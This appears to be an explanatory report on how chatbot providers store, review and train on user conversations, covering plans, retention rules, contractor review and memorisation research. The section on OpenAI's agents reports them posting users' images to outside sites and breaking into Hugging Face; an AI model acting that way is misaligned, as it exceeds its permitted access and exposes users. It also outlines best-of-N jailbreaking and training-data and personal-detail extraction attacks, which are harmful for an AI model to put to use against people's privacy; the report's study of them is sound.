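All three companies also reserve the right to keep data for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's examples in May 2026 include fraud, abuse, financial records and legal demands such as a subpoena (an order to hand over evidence). A legal hold can suspend ordinary deletion for as long as a case requires. Anthropic may also keep data to resolve disputes and "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy, wording broad enough to include some chats its systems never flagged. Google may keep data longer for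 security, fraud prevention and other legitimate business purposes.

Most of these exceptions are reasonable in principle. If deleting a chat erased every trace of it, someone running a scam through ChatGPT could destroy the evidence. The problem for other users is that the exceptions have no time limit, apart from Anthropic's figures for flagged chats, and the companies do not promise to tell people when one applies to them.

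The companies also keep smaller records besides chats. Google keeps some information, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google account. OpenAI keeps a record of each request to erase data, even a request to erase everything, so that it can show it complied.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports the company's account that in 53 instances the data was an image that a user had put into ChatGPT. The agents posted the images on image-hosting sites behind unlisted links, which do not appear in the sites' public galleries but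 can usually be opened by anyone who has the address.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". OpenAI said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had worked with the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

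The agents could reach the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on its users' data and had stored the images on its servers in a form that *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) calls anonymised. OpenAI says it removes the account details, then runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. That list does not include faces, tattoos or the view from someone's window, so a photograph that has gone through both steps may still identify the person in it, and "de-identified" is a safer word than "anonymised".

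OpenAI says it cannot link the images to user accounts. That protects the users from anyone who finds the images, but the company presumably can't tell those users what happened, so someone whose photograph was among the 53 would have to come across it by chance.

Every leaked image came from an account whose data was eligible for training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that these users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills writes that they had not opted out, which is more accurate because ChatGPT's training setting is on by default and some of them may never have seen it. The agents took the images from a pool that excluded users who had turned the setting off before uploading, unless they had rated the conversation.

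Deleting the chat would have given weaker protection, because deletion does not reach an image that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the process might not remove all personal information, and that the data might leak as a model worked. The Brussels Times found it unclear whether 53 was the number of images or of users, but Oreskovic gives it as the number of images.

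A software bug in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, so The Brussels Times overstated the 2026 incident when it called it the first known security incident at OpenAI to affect user data. Mills makes the narrower claim that it is the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. The 2023 bug involved the copy of chats in users' visible history, the 2026 incident involved the copy in training data, and neither began with an outsider breaking in to steal chats.

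Fifty-three images is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and we can't infer much from the incident about how likely any one upload is to leak. But the incident shows that a company can lose control of stored data even when it doesn't intend any new use of it, and that promises about training don't protect against this. A copy can leak only while it exists, so the risk grows with the retention period, which is three days for a temporary Gemini chat, up to five years for a de-identified Claude conversation, and unstated for the ChatGPT copies from which the images came. The count of 53 is from September and may not be final, because OpenAI expected its review of its agents' activity to take months.

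## What changes between free, paid, business and developer plans

Paying for a personal account makes almost no difference to privacy. Someone who moves from ChatGPT Free to Plus or Pro keeps the same training default and storage rules, and Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans share one set of consumer rules. A subscription buys more use of stronger models and, on some services, less advertising.

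The rules on training change when an organisation signs the contract. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train by default on data from ChatGPT workspaces for organisations, ChatGPT for Teachers or its API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's own software send prompts straight to a model. Anthropic states in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

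Whether chats are used for training by default depends more on the type of contract than on the price. In 2026 Anthropic offered scientists who lead research groups a free subscription to Claude Team, a business plan that keeps chats out of training by default. People who pay for Claude Max, a consumer plan, have to opt out.

| Plan | Training default | How long chats stay | Who controls the settings | Who else can read the chats |
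|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | On | Until the user deletes them | User | Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors |
| ChatGPT Business | Off | Until deleted | User and administrator | Possibly the administrator |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | Off | Until deleted, or a limit the organisation sets | Organisation | Authorised people in the organisation |
| OpenAI API | Off | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; longer for some features | Developer | Developer |
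| Claude Free, Pro, Max, Ultra | On | Until the user deletes them | User | Anthropic staff, in limited cases |
| Claude Team, Enterprise | Off | Until deleted; Enterprise can set a limit | Organisation | Primary Owner, through an export |
| Claude API | Off | Up to 30 days | Developer | Developer |
| Gemini, personal account | On | 18 months by default | User | Google's human reviewers |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Off | Set by the organisation | Administrator | Administrator |
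| Gemini API, free use | On, except in the EEA, UK and Switzerland | No stated limit | Developer, but with no training switch | Developer; Google's human reviewers |
| Gemini API, paid use | Off | A "limited period" | Developer | Developer |
| Copilot, personal account | On | 18 months by default | User | Microsoft staff, in limited cases |
| Copilot, work or school account | Off | Set by the organisation | IT administrator | IT administrator |

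Provider staff may also open business chats in limited cases, such as a suspected breach of the rules. School accounts generally follow the same rules as business accounts. The entries for Google Workspace, Google's office tools for organisations, are the weakest because the training entry comes from a guide for company founders, eChai Ventures' *AI privacy and safety*, and the others describe the service in 2025.

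Business terms affect whether data is used for training much more than how long it is stored. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the same retention periods for deleted conversations, flagged chats, safety scores and feedback as apply to Claude's consumer plans.

Several Microsoft products are called Copilot, and the rules that apply depend on the user's account rather than the product's name. Microsoft excludes work and school accounts from training in both Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that organisations buy for Word, Outlook and similar programs. It also promises to use an organisation's data only as the organisation instructs. But if a person opens Microsoft 365 Copilot with a personal account, those conversations also appear in consumer Copilot. Microsoft also sells developers access to models through a cloud platform called Foundry,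 where the terms depend partly on which company made the model.

### Where paying does make a difference

Google's API is the clearest case of payment changing what happens to the data. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, Google uses prompts and replies from free use to develop its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read them after Google disconnects them from the developer's account. Google tells developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. It does not use prompts and replies from paid use to improve its products, and it logs them only to detect breaches of its rules and meet legal duties.

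Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini, is free to use, but Google applies its paid terms if the account has access to a project with active billing. Google could therefore train on a prompt from an account without that access, but not on the same prompt from an account with it.

Google applies its paid data terms to free use in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It doesn't give a reason, but the likely one is stricter data-protection law.

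Most people will encounter these terms only through someone else's app. If a student builds a symptom checker on the free Gemini API, Google may train on whatever people type into it, and their "Keep activity" setting doesn't affect this. Developers who offer an app to people in the EEA, the UK or Switzerland must use the paid service. Elsewhere, someone using a small app would have to ask the developer whether it uses the free or paid service.

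OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, according to OpenAI's guide for developers.

### Accounts that belong to an employer or school

On a work account, the employer makes many of the choices that a consumer plan leaves to the user. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* tells members that their administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete their data. The administrator can also agree to share it with OpenAI for training. The organisation therefore decides whether training stays off by default, and an employee who objects may have no switch of their own. While the employee is signed in to the managed account, the employer's agreement with OpenAI applies instead of OpenAI's consumer terms and privacy policy. The employee has to ask the administrator for a copy of that agreement.

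Employees may also lose the ability to export their own data without asking. Users on any personal ChatGPT plan can request an export from the settings menu, but members of a Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspace have to ask its owner. Students on an Edu workspace can export their chats only if the administrator allows it.

On ChatGPT Enterprise, an employer's workspace owners can use the Compliance API to obtain time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and memories, according to OpenAI. They can feed these records into software that searches for evidence for lawsuits or monitors for leaks of confidential data. The API keeps its logs for 30 days, and OpenAI advises organisations that want them for longer to download them continuously. An employer that does this can keep a copy of a chat for as long as it likes, even after the employee deletes it. Only a workspace owner can create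 the credentials for the API, so not every manager has this access.

On the smaller ChatGPT Business plan, it is harder to tell what an employer can see. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online policies, recorded a revision of OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms on 28 May. The old terms said that only end users could view their conversations, while the new terms let workspace administrators view, access, export and delete them. OpenAI's notice about managed accounts covers Business, but *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* tells members that colleagues do not automatically see their chats and that the plan has no data export. These statements can all be true if administrators have to take a special step to get access. It is safer for employees to assume that their employer can get the chats if it wants them.

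The Primary Owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can request an export that may contain members' conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* Anthropic says an export leaves out anything deleted before the request, so an employee who deletes a chat keeps it out of later exports but not earlier ones. Microsoft lets IT administrators search prompts, replies and the Bing searches that the prompts trigger.

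Employers can also decide how long chats are kept. ChatGPT Enterprise owners can set a retention period of 90 days or more, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), and Claude Enterprise owners can set one as short as 30 days. If the owner sets no period, both services keep chats until someone deletes them. Claude's period runs from the last activity, and even opening a chat restarts it, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. When an owner shortens the period, Anthropic immediately schedules everything outside the new limit for permanent deletion. A short limit reduces what can leak but may also delete work an employee wanted to keep.

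If the person with the new diagnosis asks about it on their employer's account, the provider is less likely to train on the question, but the employer may be able to read it, which for many people is much worse. OpenAI lets people stay signed in to a personal and a work account at once and keeps the two separate, so the person needs to check which one is open before typing. If they opened a personal account with a work email address and the employer later verifies that it owns the email domain, the account may become a managed one, and the administrator may gain access to the data already in it.

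### Zero data retention

The strictest arrangement is **zero data retention**, a contract under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after replying. OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but under zero data retention it leaves customer content out of those logs.

Customers must apply for zero data retention, and OpenAI must approve them. They also become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. It is not available to people on Free, Go, Plus or Pro, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Individuals can benefit only indirectly, by using a product whose maker has such a contract.

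Zero data retention doesn't cover some features of OpenAI's API, including stored conversations and uploaded files, because they need storage to work. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI may keep encrypted data derived from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up responses. If its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the contract, because the law requires it to report such material.

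### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The first covered models were Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic added their successors to *Covered Models* in August and November.

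Anthropic's reason for storing conversations is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it may detect only a series of failed attempts. Espionage or extortion campaigns can also look harmless one message at a time. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, automated systems flag it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

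*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, objected that the retention requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements. This affected only customers who wanted the new models, since those who stayed on older ones kept their terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular, and wrote in a risk report quoted by Axios that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

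OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing instead. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

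The 30-day rule remains the default, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw the temporary exception, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement goes too far. Applying for the new system does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

OpenAI also allows itself exceptions. By giving written notice, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. It may then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs that staff do not normally read. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep content that its systems flag and let staff review it. The two companies' promises are therefore more alike than their announcements suggest.

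Anthropic considers consumers unaffected by the June rule because it already stored their chats, but the rule may slightly change how deletion works. Anthropic normally erases a deleted consumer chat within 30 days, but its list of covered models sets a minimum of 30 days and includes the Claude apps. The back-end copy of a deleted Fable 5.2 chat will therefore probably last the full 30 days.

### Why organisations get better terms

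The providers' explanation for the differences between plans begins with their business customers' duties to other people. Banks hold client information and law firms hold privileged documents, which they can't let a supplier reuse freely. Some of the companies Anthropic consulted must follow rules on exactly who may see certain records, such as drug-safety reports.

European data-protection law also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. On a business plan, the organisation is usually the controller and the provider is its processor. UW-Green Bay's *Microsoft Copilot*, an American university's notice to its users, describes Microsoft as a processor. A processor that trained its own models on the data without instructions would become responsible as a controller for that use. On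 a consumer plan, the provider is the controller, so it can decide to train on chats, within the limits of the law.

Safety also gives providers a good reason to store consumer chats for a few weeks, though it does not explain why they train on them. A large company has a security team that can receive an alert and investigate it. A personal account has no such team, and a user who is committing fraud can't be relied on to investigate it.

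The opposing argument is that customers with more bargaining power get more protection, and the history of the 30-day rule supports it. Anthropic developed its new system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Those customers obtained an exception less than three months after the rule took effect. Willing concludes that enterprise customers are beginning to influence how AI companies design their safety systems. By contrast, when Anthropic changed the training default for consumers in 2025, it postponed the deadline by ten days but kept the new default.

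Each explanation accounts for part of the difference between plans. Confidentiality duties and the law on processors explain why training is off for organisations, but not why it is on for everyone else. Anthropic left training off by default for consumers until 2025, and Google extends its paid data terms to free API users in Europe, so providers can offer the stronger protection to free users.

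## Human reviewers and the removal of personal details

The person most likely to read a chat is a colleague on a work account and someone who works for the provider on a personal account. In **human review**, employees or contractors read users' chats to improve the model or to police misuse. To improve the model, reviewers judge a reply and perhaps write a better one, and the company trains on the result. To police misuse, they open a chat that software has flagged or someone has reported, and decide whether the user broke the rules. Turning off the training setting normally stops review for improvement but has no effect on review for misuse.

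Google gives the clearest account of human review and the removal of personal details, on pages from June and July 2026. Its reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, assess whether Gemini's replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google excludes temporary chats, and chats held with "Keep activity" off, from this work, but they remain subject to safety review.

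In its privacy notice, Google asks people not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". On its help page, Google repeats the warning only for people with "Keep activity" on. The notice gives the better advice, because turning the setting off doesn't stop safety reviewers from seeing chats. Google also promises to disconnect chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms, but makes no such promise there about its own employees.

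At OpenAI, too, opting out stops only the review meant to improve the model. A California lawsuit, covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, describes what an abuse investigation can involve. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed and restored it the next day, even though the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. No finding supports these claims yet. If they are accurate, the safety team could see a whole account with the names left in, which makes sense for people deciding what to do about a particular user.

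Anthropic also uses human reviewers to improve its models. It told the news site 404 Media that it does this for users who switch on the training setting, and that it removes account identifiers first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. However, the setting is on by default, so users don't have to switch it on. Anthropic may review flagged chats regardless of the setting.

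### Project Lily

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by 404 Media on 14 September 2026, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts.

*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the review procedure. The contractor reads the user's prompt and writes a short summary of what the person seems to want. They then assess four answers to that prompt, marking at least three passages in each and explaining why those passages work or fail. They score each answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

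Most of the criteria concern style. Reviewers look for emojis, condescension, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy (a habit of flattering or agreeing with the user). They also mark down replies in which ChatGPT writes as if it were a person, for example by offering a recipe "as a chef". They don't check facts beyond obvious mistakes, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), and they work separately from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. One reviewer, who earned more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other.

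Four scored answers to one prompt give up to six comparisons between a better reply and a worse one. AI companies commonly train models on these comparisons so that the next version writes more like the higher-scoring answers. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that nobody hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training, but he considers the programme's size and its use of real chats new. He is probably right about the size, but OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, already described about 40 contractors who rated answers to prompts from real customers, also on a scale of 1 to 7. Those customers were mostly trying out a developer tool, whereas many ChatGPT users treat the service as a therapist or a friend.

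The contractors do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Constantin reports that this summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. OpenAI may include it because ChatGPT uses those memories when it writes replies, and a reviewer without them could not tell why a reply mentions, for example, the user's dog.

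The memory summary still makes the user easier to recognise because it combines facts from many conversations. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, describes the memory file as much smaller than the chat history and limited to what the system treats as worth keeping. All but a small fraction of the memories he examined were mundane. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see, but permits access to some of it on projects about personalisation.

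OpenAI says it runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter before contractors see them. It acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through, especially in shorter chats. On its page about the filter, OpenAI says the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

Much of what worries users is information the filter isn't meant to remove. Miranda notes that the conversations can include medical, legal and financial details. A filter for names and numbers has to leave a description of an illness in place, because a reviewer can't rate an answer about a diagnosis without reading about the diagnosis.

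404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Miranda objects that OpenAI's privacy policy mentions using personal data to improve its systems without saying that people read it. Tech Times UK, however, cites the policy's clause on access by staff and service providers, so OpenAI did disclose the practice somewhere, but few users are likely to have found it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. (European law has its own rules on what a company must tell users, which a later section covers.)

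Under OpenAI's published rules, Project Lily should not have included people who had opted out of training, unless they had rated a reply. Coverage of the leak presents turning off the training setting as the way to stay out of the project, and Miranda tells readers how to do this. Users cannot confirm that it works, because ChatGPT doesn't show them which of their chats a contractor has read.

### The lawsuit over Project Lily

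On 16 September, two days after Cox's article, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of a larger group.

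The leaked documents and OpenAI's own statements support the complaint's claim that outside contractors read real chats. The figure of millions is harder to assess because the reporting gives the number of contractors but not the number of conversations. If 300 contractors worked full time and spent half an hour on each prompt, they would get through 4,800 prompts a day, or about a million in a working year. A total in the millions is therefore possible, particularly if the programme has run for several years or each prompt takes less time.

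Whether users consented is a legal question. OpenAI can point to its help pages and to a setting that users could turn off. The plaintiffs can reply that a setting that is on by default is not evidence of what users knew.

### How software takes out names and numbers

Companies publish little about their exact methods, but the usual process is simple. Suppose the person with the new diagnosis writes, "I'm Ruth Adeyemi, 42. Dr Lowe says it's sarcoidosis. I teach physics in Leeds and my number is 07700 900123."

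1. **Detection.** Phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers have a regular form, so software can find them by pattern. Names don't, so a language model has to label each word by its surroundings. "Lowe" after "Dr" is probably a person.
2. **Replacement.** The software swaps each item for a neutral label. The message becomes: "I'm NAME, 42. Dr NAME says it's sarcoidosis. I teach physics in Leeds and my number is PHONE." Some systems insert an invented name instead, which reads more naturally and makes any name the software missed harder to spot.
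3. **Cutting the account link.** The company deletes the user ID stored with the chat or replaces it with a random code. If it uses the same code for all of one person's chats, anyone with the data can still collect them into a profile.

Short chats cause trouble at the detection step because they give the software little context. If someone types only "Tell me about Florence", Florence could be a city or the user's daughter. Ten more lines about nursery school would make the meaning clear.

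Longer chats have the opposite weakness, because they contain more details that can identify the writer even when the software has caught every name. Leeds has about 800,000 people, so if sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, affects one person in 10,000, the city has about 80 patients, and roughly one of them will be 42. The cleaned message also says that she teaches physics. Anyone who knows a physics teacher of that age with the disease knows who wrote it, although no single word identifies her. A stricter filter could also remove the age, the city and the job, but a reviewer would then find it harder to judge whether ChatGPT's advice suited her.

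### How well language models identify people

Text can still identify its writer after direct identifiers are removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose real identities they knew. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles and gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right.

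These users were easier targets than most because they had linked their accounts to their real names at some point, which suggests that they weren't hiding. Some had also written years of comments, which contain much more text than one chat.

A smaller study is closer to the case of chat services because it used conversations with a chatbot. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their work, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of them to specific published research, which in some cases was enough to identify the scientist. People who publish papers are unusually easy to trace, so six in 24 is too high an estimate for ordinary users. But Anthropic had prepared these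 interviews for the public, presumably with some care, and some of the scientists could still be identified.

A reader can also learn private facts about someone whose name they already know. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on medical cases cleaned by Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal information. They simulated an attacker who uses a few known facts about a patient to find the matching record and then reads the rest. By their measure, the tool failed to protect 74% of the information. This figure overstates the tool's weakness because the cases came from medical exam questions full of clinical detail, which the tool isn't designed to remove. The test does show that removing names leaves such detail exposed to a relative or an employer who can guess which record to look for.

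Contractors paid by the hour to rate emojis have little reason to look for the author of a prompt, and OpenAI binds its reviewers to confidentiality. The greater danger is that the cleaned chats will be passed on to others. Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, could see real users' prompts because someone shared them despite the confidentiality rules. 404 Media had no interest in exposing the users, but another recipient might try to identify them with an agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built, which cost only a few dollars per person to run.

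### Why companies want people to read chats

The case for human review is strongest for safety systems. Unless people read some of the flagged chats, the company cannot tell how often its software is wrong, and it might ban innocent users or miss dangerous ones. Doe alleges in the lawsuit that a human reviewer made the wrong decision, which is an argument for better reviewers and clearer rules, not for ending human review.

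Reviewers also catch faults that users don't report. People rarely complain about flattery, so thumbs-up ratings can reward it, but an outside reader may notice it. Cox connects Project Lily's rules on sycophancy with lawsuits that partly blame several suicides on GPT-4o, an over-agreeable earlier model.

The number of chats a company needs to read depends on what it wants to know. OpenAI can estimate how often ChatGPT flatters people, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, by reading a random sample of at most about 9,600 chats, however many users it has. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 chats would turn up in only about one in ten samples of that size. Companies therefore use software to pick out likely cases of rare, serious faults and have people check them. Training needs far more examples than measurement does, which probably explains why OpenAI hired hundreds of readers.

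A company could instead read only chats from people who had explicitly agreed. This would fail for safety work, because the users who matter most would be the least likely to volunteer. It would suit Project Lily much better, because reviewers can judge whether a reply is condescending or has too many emojis without the chats of people who never knew the setting existed. Volunteers may differ from other users, but OpenAI already accepts a sample that excludes people who opted out.

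## What training leaves in a model

Training on a chat changes the model even if no reviewer reads the chat. Opting out later does not undo the change, because the model does not store the chat as a separate record that the company could simply delete.

### Why a company cannot subtract one chat

Training consists of a long series of small corrections. The software gives the model a batch of texts and measures how well it predicted each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It then shifts the parameters, also called weights, in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In its simplest form, one step is

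θ_new = θ_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ stands for all the weights, B is the number of texts in the batch, each g is the correction calculated from one text, and η sets the size of the step. The chat about the diagnosis produces one of these corrections. That correction changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and other texts change the same weights, so no weight or group of weights is a record of that chat.

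Even if the company had saved that one correction, reversing it would not restore the model. The chat changed the weights that every later step started from, so without the chat the later corrections would have been different. The only exact method is to go back to the version before the chat and repeat the training that followed.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one text changes a model. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose training data and data order are public. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, they randomly chose one to train on. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo's training with the chosen documents swapped in, and compared the result with the published model.

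After the model had trained on a document once, each token in it became about 2% more probable, on average, relative to the document's untrained partner. Scientific papers that the team had not inserted also became about 4% more probable, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. The effect of a document faded as training went on, and documents from roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. However, 89% of the average effect survived the further training that turns the model into an assistant.

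Although a model keeps no archive of its training texts, some of them leave a strong enough trace that it can repeat them.

### Getting a model to repeat its training text

**Memorisation** is a model's ability to reproduce particular pieces of its training data, and **extraction** means getting it to do so. The usual method is to give the model the start of a text and check whether it continues with the rest. A failed attempt does not prove that the model has memorised nothing, because a different prompt might succeed.

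A match between a model's output and its training text has to be long enough to rule out coincidence before it counts as memorisation. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) puts the accepted minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticises a study of copyrighted books for counting matches of only five words, because a good model can easily write a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorised it.

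A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. Researchers therefore have to check the email addresses and phone numbers a model produces against its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested a model called GPT-J-6B with 5,000 blank email headers. The model's replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in its training data, in a public collection of emails from the American company Enron.

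Commercial chatbots also reproduce training text. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) showed this for the first time on a deployed chatbot. The attack cost $200 and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training data, according to 404 Media. When 404 Media tried to repeat it, ChatGPT refused the request. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained long passages of famous books from four commercial models, two of which complied with a plain request.

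Those cases involve published text, which may appear in the training data many times. The same is probably true of personal details that chatbots give to strangers. Gizmodo (2026) describes a software developer in Israel who received customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Such numbers may come from training data, as people assume, or from a web search if the chatbot can run one.

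### Experiments on user conversations

Private chats are more likely to leave a recoverable trace when they are used for **fine-tuning**, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. Fine-tuning often repeats each text several times, and less training follows that could erase the trace.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested this on conversations resembling those in a chat service. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend them into longer exchanges, in which an invented user asks for help with tasks such as emailing a doctor. The invented users had names, birth dates, cities and email addresses, and each appeared in between two and three conversations on average. They fine-tuned models on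 these conversations, then tried to recover a named person's details.

The attack gives the model a phrase such as "The email of Todd Vasquez is" and searches for the most probable endings. It then lowers the ranking of answers the model would favour for anybody, such as big cities. The results below are for the medical conversations and assume that the attacker knows only the person's name and can make 50 guesses. Some guesses succeed even before fine-tuning, because many people base their email address on their name or live in well-known cities.

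| Model and detail sought | Correct answer among 50 guesses, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, city | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, city | 2.9% | 8.1% |

The increase from the first column to the second is the leak that fine-tuning caused. Attackers almost never extracted birth dates. An attacker who knew more about the person usually did better, so a relative who knows someone's symptoms is a greater threat than a stranger.

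The Gemini result is the closest to a commercial chat service, but Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned the model themselves on a small set of conversations. They could also see the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, while an ordinary ChatGPT user sees only the reply. They made sure the personal details appeared in the assistant's replies, because standard fine-tuning teaches a model to predict replies and not what the user typed.

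Details that appear only in the user's text seem to leave a weaker trace. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital reports. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the reports but not in the plans. When prompted with the words that came just before a name, the model produced the right name once before fine-tuning and once after. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the model gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but these covered only 15 different names both times. A user is therefore probably more exposed if ChatGPT writes their address into a letter than if they only mention it.

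Larger models tend to leak more, though not in every experiment. Furukawa and Oprea tried to find people's email addresses using five guesses and a summary of the person's symptoms. Fine-tuning lowered their success rate by 0.6 percentage points on a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points on one with 7 billion and 13.8 points on one with 14 billion. Szep and colleagues found that larger models produced more correct names even without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

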